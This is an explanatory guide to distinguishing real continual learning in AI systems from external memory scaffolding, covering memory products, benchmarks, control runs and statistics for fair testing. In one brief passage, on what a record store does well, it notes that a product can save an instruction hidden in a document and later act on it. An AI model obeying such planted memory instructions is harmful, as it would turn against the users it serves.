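# How to tell continual learning from better memory scaffolding in AI systems

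## What it means for a deployed AI system to learn

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its release without losing the abilities it already had. The term comes from research on neural networks, where it referred more narrowly to further training of the network itself. Researchers now also apply it to chat assistants and coding tools that write notes about past work and read them back later. Both kinds of system can improve with use, but the first stores what it learns in the network and the second stores it in notes, so a test has to look for different things in each.

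### Training, freezing and the context window

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* explains that models pick up general patterns and do not store text the way a database does.

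After that the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing is easy to miss. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic engineer who described the model as one static file that tens of thousands of servers load and that doesn't change after loading. Models are frozen mainly because updating them continually is costly and complicated, so most agents (models that work through tasks with the help of tools) run on frozen models, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026).

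Companies can train a deployed model further on its users' conversations, but that training usually goes into a later version, and the version in use stays as it was. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A few narrow products work differently. Lawfare reported that the coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, but that by early 2026 no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

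If the weights stay fixed, anything a user tells the model has to reach it through the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while writing a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The maximum size for Anthropic's current flagship models is a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The application resends the whole window at every turn, so a conversation feels continuous only because the window still contains the earlier turns.

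Besides supplying facts, text in the context window can give a model examples or instructions that improve its performance without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the window contains three of a firm's invoices with the accounting codes a clerk gave them, and a fourth without a code, a capable model will often code the fourth by the firm's scheme, even though its training never covered that firm. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for learning agents, traces the first broad demonstration of in-context learning in large language models to 2020.

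In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) write the probability that a model produces an output X as P(X | θ, C), where θ is the trained parameters and C is the contents of the context window. Changing either θ or C can change the model's behaviour, and in-context learning changes C. Some theoretical work holds that, in simplified networks, processing a set of examples amounts to an implicit training step. Xu and colleagues accept this but reply that the model loses the acquired competence when the examples are removed.

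### Four places where experience can persist

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where an agent can keep experience. They last from minutes to years and differ considerably in who can inspect and remove their contents.

The current context lasts for one session, and opening a new conversation clears it. In a long session, when the context window is nearly full, the application replaces parts of the context with a summary it has the model write, which may omit details. The context is mostly ordinary text that whoever runs the application can read. The user sees the conversation, but often not the instructions and notes that the product places before the first message.

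As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values, called activations, for each token. A provider can save these so that the model does not have to process the same opening text twice. OpenAI's developer guide to prompt caching gives a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models, at the developer's choice, and a maximum of 24 hours. Developers cannot clear OpenAI's cache manually. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of 5 minutes or an hour, with deletion promptly afterwards. A person cannot read the saved activations as a lesson, and they work only with the model that produced them.

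The difficulty of inspecting saved activations matters less for someone testing a commercial product. OpenAI's system reuses a saved state only when a new request begins with exactly the same material, and caching does not change how the model generates its answer. A commercial cache therefore saves time and money, but it cannot carry a correction into a prompt that does not already contain it. The difficulty does matter for some research systems, which use activations as a working memory with slots that they update as they run.

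A memory store is any record outside the model that the software can feed back later: notes, past cases, a user profile, files describing a skill. It lasts from one session to the next until somebody edits or deletes it. In an example from Anthropic's explainer, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the assistant writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the first message of a new conversation. The memory store is the easiest of the four places to audit, since a person with access can open the record, correct it, keep old versions or delete it. The system can still forget what is in the store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that an old entry can remain intact but drop so far down the search results that the system never finds it.

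A deployed system can also learn through changes to its trained parameters, or weights, if its experience in deployment causes those changes. Weights that have stayed the same since release don't count, however much the model can do with them. A change to the weights lasts until further training overwrites it or the developer restores an earlier version. Only someone who has the model files can inspect the change, and the weights don't show which conversation caused it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a stored document that causes harm can be deleted, whereas removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the model's parameters, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

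An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a model whose main weights stay fixed, makes this less drastic. Its parameters are as hard to interpret as any others, but the operator can switch off the whole adapter or restore an earlier copy. For this reason, Xu and colleagues want developers to confine lasting updates to adapters of limited scope.

### Two definitions of learning

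For a long time, researchers needed only one definition of learning, a change in a network's weights. The field's main problem was catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first, as research from 1989 had already shown. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) calls learning through weight changes in-weight learning to distinguish it from in-context learning. Language models then made it possible to add a skill by adding text, and according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a system's ability began to move from its parameters to external memory and the context window.

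*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong by Rohan Subramani and colleagues, uses a broad definition, under which an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. The updates may be to the weights, the context window, a memory bank, the surrounding software or the tools. A file of notes that a coding assistant keeps about a project qualifies as an early form. Learning within a very long context also qualifies, though Subramani and colleagues consider it weaker than a weight update that persists indefinitely. How *effective* a continual learner is depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge or abilities from those updates, and how well it keeps its existing abilities.

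*Continual Learning Exam* puts the same idea into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is everything the system keeps outside them, e is the latest experience and U is the update procedure. For a frozen model, the right-hand side returns θ unchanged and a new s, which still counts as learning on the broad definition.

Broad definitions of learning differ on whether a change must improve behaviour, which matters for testing. The LessWrong sequence's basic criterion requires only a persistent update, which even a useless note would satisfy. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also allows the change to be anywhere in the system, but it requires the system to later retrieve the changed memory, use it, and behave better as a result. It proposes measuring this by comparing a system that has kept its accumulated memory with a matched one that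 starts without it. This definition is more useful because a tester has nothing to measure if a claim of learning can be true without any effect on behaviour. Learning in the broad sense will therefore mean lasting *improvement* of the whole system through experience, wherever the change occurs.

Xu, Dai and Zhang defend a strict definition, under which learning after deployment requires a durable change in θ, meaning base weights, persistent adapters or policies trained from experience. If an agent only writes and retrieves text, θₜ = θ₀ however long its notes grow. They compare it to a person with a diary, who benefits from a written lesson only when they consult the diary and the situation is similar enough to lead them to the right page, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They describe calling the diary learning as "treating a memo as a mind". The Oxford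 initiative draws the same line, excluding both document retrieval and remembered chats from continual learning.

The boundary between learning and memory scaffolding is not always clear. A system might use a small trained component to choose which past cases to show a frozen language model, and keep updating that component's parameters based on results. Xu and colleagues count this as real adaptation, but *Continual Learning Exam* classifies such a controller as part of s, outside the model. The same product could therefore pass the strict test under one interpretation and fail it under the other, so anyone reporting a result should name the component that changed.

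The two sides are closer on engineering than their vocabulary suggests. Xu and colleagues think retrieval was the right thing to ship because it is reversible and easy to audit, and they recommend keeping it alongside a separate channel for weight updates. The LessWrong sequence says there is a strong case that some of what people want from continual learning will need weight updates, since current models handle large amounts of interrelated material in the context window badly. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a memory store should count as part of the learner.

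### Three claims inside "it learns"

Suppose an assistant built on a language model drafts invoices for a firm with a London branch. It keeps writing dates in the American style, with the month first. On Tuesday the office manager corrects it. From Thursday on, it puts the day first, and she tells her colleagues that the assistant has learned. She could mean any of the following.

1. The system improves through experience.
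2. The improvement goes beyond looking up stored cases.
3. The model itself has changed.

Suppose a manager corrects the date format on an invoice for a London client, and the next invoice has the right format. The assistant may have saved the corrected invoice, which the software now puts in the context whenever a London client comes up. In that case, we can say only that the system has improved. The assistant may instead have written down a rule to put the day first for British and Irish clients, which would also fix Dublin invoices that nobody has asked for yet. Or the vendor may have trained an adapter on the firm's corrections, so that the format comes out right without a note in the context. The manager would see the same invoice in each case. She would also see it if her correction had done nothing and the vendor had switched to a newer model in the meantime, and then it would be wrong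 to say even that the system had improved because of her correction.

None of the claims implies another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rule stored as text can cover new cases without any change to the weights. After a weight update, a system may have only memorised the training examples, and they leave open how to distinguish this from real generalisation. An update can also make the system worse.

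Xu and colleagues use arithmetic to show what "beyond looking up" involves. In their example, 20 billing rules interact in pairs, which makes 190 combinations. A store holds worked examples of 95 of them, and the frozen model handles combinations without a stored example correctly at most 40% of the time. Its accuracy over all combinations therefore cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Reaching 90% would require stored examples of at least 159 combinations, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from covering more cases. A suitable learner that had extracted the underlying rule from the examples could need far fewer.

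The argument depends on the 40% figure. If the model can work out the rule from the examples in its context, that figure rises, and once it reaches the target, the argument no longer distinguishes the two designs. Xu and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that they have not run an experiment on a frontier model with equal computing budgets for both designs. The figure should be measured in each domain.

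Each of the five tests bears mainly on one of the claims:

| Test | What it asks | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curves across repeated tasks | Do scores rise with experience, against the same system starting with none? | The system improves |
| Retention of old skills | Did the improvement cost abilities the system had before? | The system improves, on balance |
| Transfer to unseen related tasks | Does experience help where no stored case fits? | The improvement goes beyond lookup |
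| Wipe of stored memory | How much of the improvement remains once the memory stores are empty? | The model has changed (indirect evidence) |
| Weight updates in deployment | Did experience in use alter the trained parameters? | The model has changed (direct evidence) |

In the invoice case, the office manager could first wipe the store by deleting the assistant's notes and saved invoices, then open a new conversation and ask for a London invoice. If the month comes first again, the correction was in the store, and the assistant has still learned in the broad sense. If the day still comes first, the vendor may have trained the model on her corrections, there may be a second store she did not know about, or the newer model may have got British dates right from the start. She could also ask for a Dublin invoice before deleting anything, to see whether the assistant applies Tuesday's correction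 to a client she didn't mention when she made it.

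## Why memory products are easily mistaken for learning

If the office manager's assistant is an ordinary commercial product, the most likely explanation for Thursday's correct invoice is that the software had saved a note. Xu and colleagues describe the common design as a loop in which the software writes something to an external store during one session, then searches the store for similar entries during a later session and puts what it finds into the context window. The model itself does not change between the sessions.

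### One correction, from Tuesday to Thursday

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the product can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. A saved memory is a short record, kept separately from the chat, that ChatGPT creates when the user asks for it or when a detail looks useful. Tuesday's correction may therefore exist only in the conversation, or also as a saved memory such as "put the day first on invoices for London clients". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats and advises people to use saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind.

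Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their own assistants, uses a language model to make some decisions about individual stored records while the system runs. MemGPT, the research system that led to the company Letta, moves information between the context window and a larger archive, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk.

The software then needs a way to find the note again. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, group the methods by how they index text. The simplest method matches words. A second uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A third arranges records in a graph or a tree, and Hu and colleagues put Mem0 in this group. They describe ChatGPT's memory as combining explicit preferences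 with retrieval from earlier conversations.

On Thursday the manager types "Draft the March invoice for the Camden office", which mentions neither London nor dates. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to help. If a product does search here, a word index will probably miss the note. An embedding index has a better chance, because Camden is part of London and the two names appear in similar texts. The software then places the closest few entries in the context window with the request. Some products load their most important notes at the start of every conversation instead of searching for them, as in Anthropic's example of the preference stated on a Tuesday.

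The frozen model now receives the request along with a sentence about London clients, and it treats that sentence much as it would if the manager had just typed it. It could already write 17/03/2026 before Tuesday, because its training data included both date formats. The only addition on Tuesday was a sentence about which format to use for this firm.

MemGPT and similar systems can repeat the search, reading what came back and looking again before they answer. That helps with vague requests.

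### Rewriting the notes between sessions

A memory store that only grows fills up with repeats and outdated entries, so many products consolidate their notes in the background. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes it as a process, introduced in April 2025, that picks out and curates useful information from a user's chat history. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a new version began rolling out on 4 June 2026, partly to deal with stale memories. Users see a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating, whereas the older feature kept an explicit list of items.

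Suppose the manager has corrected dates for clients in London, Leeds and Dublin. Overnight, a language model reads the three notes and replaces them with one: "British and Irish clients expect the day first." On Friday the assistant dates a Cork invoice correctly, though nobody had ever corrected one. This is real generalisation, and it happened while nobody was using the product, so it looks a lot like learning. But the overnight process only rewrote text. It didn't change the weights of the model that wrote the rule or the model that reads it on Friday.

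MemGPT's developers concede that just appending raw experience is a poor approximation of learning, and they propose "sleep-time compute" as a remedy. Xu and colleagues reply that this process also rewrites tokens and does not change the weights.

Rewriting memories can also do harm. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites work in which repeated rewriting by a language model made a memory store more useful at first and then less useful, while systems that kept the raw episodes stayed competitive. If the software generalises too early, it turns one odd case into a rule. If it compresses too much, it drops the conditions under which a rule held, so a rule about "London clients" becomes a rule about "clients". Some systems therefore consolidate an observation only after it has recurred. A product can thus get worse with use while its model stays the same, so a decline, like an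 improvement, doesn't show that the model's weights are changing.

### Where the confusion comes from

The behaviour is the same whether the model has learned the correction or is using a saved note, and the product's display doesn't always reveal which. ChatGPT can list sources under a response, such as a saved memory or a past chat. If the London note appears there, the manager has a good explanation for the date format. But she can't take an empty list as proof that the model has learned her correction, because OpenAI cautions that the list may omit factors that shaped the response.

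The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Reflexion, an agent design from 2023, has the model write a critique of its own failed attempt, store the critique, and read it before trying again. The Reflexion paper calls this "verbal reinforcement learning", although reinforcement learning normally means adjusting a network's weights according to rewards, and Reflexion doesn't adjust any weights. Product descriptions are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that memories "evolve with your interactions", and iClarified describes dreaming as a way to "learn from past conversations". Both phrases are fair if learning is meant broadly, but a reader who knows the word from machine learning will take them as claims about training.

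Specialists' use of the term "continual learning" doesn't reliably distinguish learning from memory either. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now largely treat continual learning as managing context and limiting forgetting. They consider this view incomplete because the point of continual learning is to increase a model's competence as the world changes. A company that announces "continual learning" may therefore be using the term as much of the field does and still be describing a frozen model with external memory.

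Vendors also upgrade the base model while the notes accumulate, so a fair comparison has to control for the model. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Those are large gains for users, but we can't credit them to the memory system alone without knowing that the same model produced the answers in both years.

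LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two of the best-known benchmarks for AI memory, each supply a finished history of conversations and ask questions about it. Hu and colleagues count about 7,500 questions in LoCoMo, on histories of roughly 10,000 tokens, and 500 in LongMemEval, on histories of 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. Of the memory skills they list, they classify both benchmarks as testing only accurate retrieval. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) call such tests essentially reading comprehension with a long input and a short answer.

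*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which a recall score rose without any change to the model. The experiment ran LoCoMo with one fixed model that searched the raw conversation history, and varied how much history was stored and how much retrieved text the model could read for each question. With an eighth of the history stored, raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens added 0.89 points to the score. With the full history stored, the same change added 3.82 points. These gains came from storing more text and letting the model read more of it. They matter to someone buying a memory product, but they don't show whether experience made the system better at its work.

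### Four steps from a record to better work

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path from a stored record to better behaviour into four steps: preservation, access, utilization and effect. The manager's correction can fail at any of these steps.

1. Preservation: the record has to stay in the store. A background rewrite condenses Tuesday's chat to "the user is particular about invoices", and the date format is gone.
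2. Access: the search has to bring the record into the context window. The note about London is intact, but the request names only the client, and the search returns five notes about that client's payment terms.
3. Utilization: the model has to take the record into account. The note is in the window next to an old invoice template with the month first, and the model copies the template.
4. Effect: the work has to get better. The model puts the day first, as asked, but the firm's accounting software reads dates in the American order and files an invoice of 4 July under 7 April.

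In the fourth case every part of the memory system worked and the result was still worse than before.

The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the least reliable step limits the whole chain. Suppose the manager makes 100 corrections. The store keeps 98, the search finds 70 of them when they matter, the model follows 50, and 45 lead to a better invoice. If the later steps kept their success rates, a perfect store would raise the 45 only to about 46, while halving the search's misses, from 28 to 14, would raise the 45 to 54. Keeping more entries in the store can also make the search less reliable, because each entry competes with more others.

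Recall benchmarks mainly measure preservation and access. They also involve a little utilization, since the model has to read the answer off the retrieved text, but the question already makes clear that the record matters. On Thursday, by contrast, the assistant has to apply the user's date format for London in the middle of another job, without being asked about it. A system with an excellent LoCoMo score could fail the third and fourth steps every time.

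### Benchmarks that ask for more than recall

Hu and colleagues' MemoryAgentBench gives a system material in chunks over many turns, so the system has to build up its memory as it goes. The benchmark has 2,071 questions on histories of about 100,000 to 1.44 million tokens. Two of the four skills it tests are accurate retrieval and understanding a very long text as a whole. The other two relate more closely to learning.

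Hu and colleagues call the first of these test-time learning, which they define as picking up new behaviours or skills in deployment without additional training. In one task, the system reads bank customers' messages, each labelled with one of 77 purposes, and then has to label messages it hasn't seen, so no stored record contains the answer. But a new message may closely resemble an old one, and a good search engine could then do well by copying the old label, without having worked out any general pattern.

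In the other task, selective forgetting, the system receives a fact and later a rewritten version that contradicts it. It should answer from the newer version, even when the question requires combining several facts. A perfect archive isn't enough, because it contains both versions. Hu and colleagues tested systems that read the whole history, systems that search it, and systems that manage their own notes, and none mastered all four skills.

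Unlike MemoryAgentBench, Ai and colleagues' MemoryBench has a simulated user who responds to the system's answers on a set of training tasks. The user may explain what was wrong, click "like" or "dislike", or just copy the answer. The system can store all of this and is then scored on separate test tasks, which is much closer to the office manager's situation. MemoryBench draws on 11 existing datasets in general, legal and academic domains, with about 20,000 cases in two languages.

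Ai and colleagues tested Mem0, two other memory systems (A-Mem and MemoryOS), and plain search over the feedback logs, mostly with the same small language model. They conclude that existing memory systems make poor use of feedback about *how* to do a task, and are neither effective nor efficient enough to keep learning from users. Because the model was mostly the same, this is decent evidence that a better-designed memory store isn't enough to get a system through the last two steps. However, a language model played the users and helped score the answers. Human annotators had trouble distinguishing its comments from real ones, which suggests the wording was realistic, but real users might complain about different things.

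MemoryBench doesn't care where the improvement sits, so a high score would establish learning in the broad sense and leave the strict question open.

### A robot system that grows while its networks stay frozen

In September 2026 Skylark Labs, working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, presented a robot system that the company says keeps learning after deployment. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) uses very strong language, describing three "cortices" for sensing, reasoning and action, and a memory modelled on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that records new episodes quickly.

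All three cortices are frozen once the robot leaves the lab. After that, only a store of "competence capsules" changes. Each capsule holds a movement the robot has made, the positions of the objects involved, some numerical corrections, and a key that identifies the situation. When the robot meets a new scene, it computes a key, looks for the nearest stored keys, and shifts the stored movement geometrically to fit where the objects are now.

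The robot writes a new capsule if the frozen policy's confidence drops, the situation is near the edge of what the closest capsule covers, and the sensors then confirm that the action succeeded. A typical case is lifting a heavier shield than the one in the demonstration. Unused capsules fade, and the software merges near-duplicates. A memory product also writes, indexes, searches and consolidates records, but here the records are movements, and the result goes to the robot's controls without passing through a context window.

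Singh and colleagues acknowledge that "growth is the only learning happening here", where growth means adding new capsules. By their own account, then, the robot does not learn after deployment in the strict sense, though it does in the broad sense if it improves. A defender could answer that the capsules, unlike written notes, contain numbers that directly alter the robot's actions. But no training produces those numbers, and each set stays in a separate record that an operator can remove.

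Whether the robot improves, and by how much, depends on the figure one picks. The headline is a rise in success on individual skills from 74.0% to 87.9%, or 13.9 points. Average success on whole missions rose from 70.3% to 80.5%. Task success on the five physical platforms, which the paper presents as a before-and-after pair, went up by only 1.8 to 2.4 points:

| Platform | Before growth | After growth | Gain in points |
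|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 68.6% | 70.8% | 2.2 |
| Quadruped | 59.7% | 61.9% | 2.2 |
| Humanoid | 60.8% | 63.2% | 2.4 |
| Drone | 71.5% | 73.9% | 2.4 |
| Off-road vehicle | 68.5% | 70.3% | 1.8 |

Singh and colleagues caution that the skill, task and mission figures use different units and can't be derived from one another. But robot buyers want finished tasks, and the measured benefit of experience for finishing tasks is small. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so the true benefit could be smaller or larger. It also doesn't report the control needed to show whether the new capsules caused the gain, which would be to run each platform through the same sequence of new conditions with writing switched off.

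The paper also tested the alternative, which was to train an adapter for a standard robot policy called π0 on the same experience. The policy's success rate with the arm fell from 59.2% to 52.6%. This favours keeping new experience in records, but a poorly tuned adapter would give the same result, and the paper leaves out much of the detail about tuning the competing systems.

### What a store of records does well

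Xu and colleagues don't call a memory store learning, but they often prefer one for information that changes or that applies only to one user, such as a firm's date formats. If the London branch closes, the manager can delete one line, and the rest of the assistant's behaviour should stay the same. A store can also record the source of each entry and grow without a bigger model.

The same openness also creates a risk. When a product writes to its store automatically, it can save an instruction hidden in a document it reads on Monday, and that instruction can influence what it does on Friday.

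Deleting a memory also takes care. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the product refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the original. OpenAI says that to remove something completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then clear it from the summary, files and connected apps. The company may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Remembered information, like conversations, can also reach a later model through training unless the user has opted out. Deleting a record doesn't necessarily delete the notes that the software derived from it during consolidation. If the manager's correction about London was a mistake, she could delete it and the software might still put the day first on every invoice to Cork.

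## Setting up a fair comparison before testing

The office manager can wipe her assistant's notes or ask it for a Dublin invoice, but the result means little without a comparison. Before the five tests, she should list everything that could carry experience, decide what to compare the assistant with, choose tasks that experience could help with, and work out how many of them she needs.

### An inventory of stored experience

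| What could carry experience | In the invoice assistant | What an outside customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Conversations containing her corrections | All of it |
| Notes and user profiles | "Put the day first for London clients" | Often a list or summary, which may be incomplete |
| Skill files | A written procedure for British invoices | Everything if they are on her computer, otherwise only what the vendor displays |
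| Search indexes | Embeddings of past invoices | Only their effects |
| Caches | Saved activations for the opening text | Nothing, though she can wait for them to expire |
| Files the agent changed | An edited invoice template | Everything, if she kept a copy from before |
| Adapters | Extra parameters trained on the firm's corrections | Nothing, unless the vendor discloses them |
| Model version | The model behind the product | A name, and sometimes a date |

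Files in the agent's workspace are easy to overlook. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales-forecasting task where the agent's working folder carries over from one year's forecast to the next, so the agent can keep its code and statistical models it has trained. A tester who deleted only the agent's notes would leave any trained models in the folder.

A single memory feature can also use several stores. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) started each task from nothing in every outside system it compared by clearing the embeddings, the graph linking the records, the data describing them, and the temporary context.

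For the items she can't see, the manager can ask the vendor in writing what it keeps for each account and whether it trains anything on it. She should also record the model name and date of every run. The vendor may change the model without changing its name, but sending it the same prompts at intervals can reveal some changes.

### Defining the gain

In a stateful run, the system keeps everything it has accumulated from earlier tasks. In a reset run, the same system does the same task, at the same date, with nothing accumulated. The gain is the difference between them:

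gain = score of the stateful run − score of the reset run

Suppose the assistant got 55% of invoices right in January and 75% in June, and a reset run in June gets 70%. The firm's corrections account for 5 points of the improvement. The other 15 came from something else, probably a newer model, but a tester who compared June with January would have credited the corrections with all 20. The reset run therefore has to use the same model version. It also has to happen on the same date, because a vendor can change the instructions, search software and tools around a model without renaming it.

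Subtracting the scores task by task also controls for difficulty, since a hard invoice lowers both scores, and it separates learning from ability. For example, a strong model may get 95% of invoices right in both runs, which makes it a good product but shows no measurable learning from the firm.

Asawa and colleagues compare products with different starting scores by dividing each product's gain by the room it had left for improvement. A rise from 60% to 70% is a quarter of the 40 points available, while a rise from 90% to 95% is half of the 10 points available. This ratio becomes unreliable near 100%, where a lucky result on one task can change it a lot, so a tester should also report the gain in percentage points.

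The test shouldn't add to the experience being measured. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* by freezing an agent's notes at several checkpoints and testing a read-only copy on tasks the agent never learns from.

### Control runs and the explanations they remove

A positive gain means that the accumulated material helped, but it may have helped only by giving the model more to read or more time to think. Each of these control runs removes one rival explanation:

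| Control run | How to set it up | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Turn the memory feature off, or use the plain model | The model could already do the task |
| Full history | Put all the earlier tasks and corrections in the context window, without the memory system | Any way of supplying more text would have helped as much |
| Fixed document collection | Let the system search documents chosen before the first task, and save nothing new | Ordinary search is enough |
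| Equal computation | Turn memory off and allow the same number of tokens or attempts per task | The system had more time to think |
| Fresh account | Give a new account the same tasks on the same day | The vendor upgraded the product for everyone |

A no-memory run isn't always the same as a reset run. In a reset run, the memory software is still working, with its extra instructions and steps, but its stores are empty. Those instructions can help by themselves. Lin and colleagues compared a method that writes reflections on past trading tasks with a baseline that kept nothing between tasks. The method scored about 0.16 higher on new tasks, on the benchmark's own scale. Switching off access to its reflections lowered its score by only 0.015. Noise may account for some of that, but most of the advantage apparently didn't depend on anything the method had stored.

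The full-history control may outperform a memory product. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark in which leaving recent history in the context window beat several purpose-built memory systems. If a product only ties with this control, its way of selecting and organising notes hasn't made the work any better, though it may still be cheaper to run.

Many memory systems make extra model calls to write, search or check their notes, so the systems being compared must use the same amount of computation. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), for example, controls for this with a version that has no memory but generates five candidate answers for each task. It also includes runs that retrieve random records or records from other decisions. If these runs do as well as those with the correct records, the content of the memory can't explain the gain.

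*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) gives the clearest example of a control changing a study's conclusion. GPT-4o mini, a small model, steered a simulated car as it merged onto a highway, choosing one action per second. Without memory, it avoided a collision in 51 of 100 merges. Two memory systems, each built from the same eight practice drives, raised that number to 66 and 67. When Jia and Li replaced the memories with irrelevant text, matched in length to the longer of the two memory prompts, the number rose to 80.

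This is probably because the extra text made the model brake earlier, which is nearly always safe in this task. A script that only slowed down avoided 98 out of 100 collisions.

Jia and Li then rebuilt both memories from nine other sets of practice drives, and neither system beat the no-memory run with any of them. Averaged over all ten sets, memory lowered the success rate by about 20 points. The test used a weak model in a simple simulator, and a stronger model avoided almost every collision with or without memory, so the result is little evidence of how useful memory is elsewhere. But it is a good reason to add a run with irrelevant text of equal length whenever a product puts a lot of material in the context window.

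A fresh account is probably the most useful control for an outside customer, because it needs no access to the vendor's systems and starts without any of the firm's records, including those the manager can't see. She should copy over any settings she wrote herself on the first day, since the system didn't learn those from experience. Vendors sometimes release a change to some accounts before others, so it's better to open several fresh accounts and alternate between them and the old one during the day.

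### Tasks on which learning could show

Even an excellent learner will show no gain if the tasks are poorly chosen. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark requires that a system start well below the best possible score, that the tasks share some structure the model couldn't have learned in training, and that feedback during the tasks reveal this structure.

One of their tasks uses a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. The reviews of electronics are in a table called "g2_reviews", and the column showing whether a purchase was verified is "vrf". Electronics prices are in whole cents, while other departments use dollars. The agent has to answer 40 questions in ordinary English, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and a correct answer earns more if it took fewer queries:

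reward = 1 − queries used / 15

Suppose the agent has to count the verified purchases in electronics. If it already knows the labels, it needs one query and earns 14/15, or 0.93. If it has to find the table and column first, it may need three queries and earn 12/15, or 0.80. Knowing the labels therefore adds 0.13 on that question. A model can soon learn what "g2" means in this database from the results of its queries, but not from general training.

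A set of unrelated exam questions is a poor test of continual learning. Answering a question about contract law doesn't help a model answer one about organic chemistry, and a model that scores well probably learned the material in training. A lack of improvement on such a set is therefore no evidence that a product can't learn.

A gain on unrelated questions needs explaining too. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026) tested memory methods on 50 expert-level questions from dozens of academic fields. GPT-5.4 got 2% right without memory and an average of 10% with a method that stores reasoning strategies. The method may have taught the model a general habit, such as checking its work, but the questions have so little in common that a tester should run the equal-computation and irrelevant-text controls before calling the gain learning.

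For the office manager, the firm's private accounting codes would make a better test than date formats, which any capable model already knows.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the reset run gets 60% of its tasks right and the stateful run gets 70%. With the standard formulas that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the 95% margin on the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each from n separate tasks, is:

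1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 tasks per run, the sum under the root is 0.24/100 + 0.21/100 = 0.0045. Its square root is about 0.067, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points. The 10-point gain could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23, so the tester can't distinguish it from zero. With 400 tasks per run, the margin falls to about 7 points and the range narrows to a gain of 3 to 17.

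Small tests also miss real gains. If the true gain were ten points, a test with 100 tasks per run would detect it only about a third of the time. With 400 tasks per run, it would detect the gain about 85% of the time.

Giving both runs the same tasks can narrow the margin of error without adding more tasks. Suppose both runs process the same 100 invoices. The stateful run gets 14 right that the reset run gets wrong, and the reverse happens 4 times. The difference is still ten points, but the margin is now about 8, so the gain is distinguishable from zero. Pairing helps here because the two runs get the same result on most invoices. If their results had differed on 46 invoices, with the stateful run right on 28 and the reset run right on 18, the margin would still be 13.

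Repeating each task also helps, because the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averages over many tasks vary less but still differ between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, with identical settings each time. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero didn't remove the variation.

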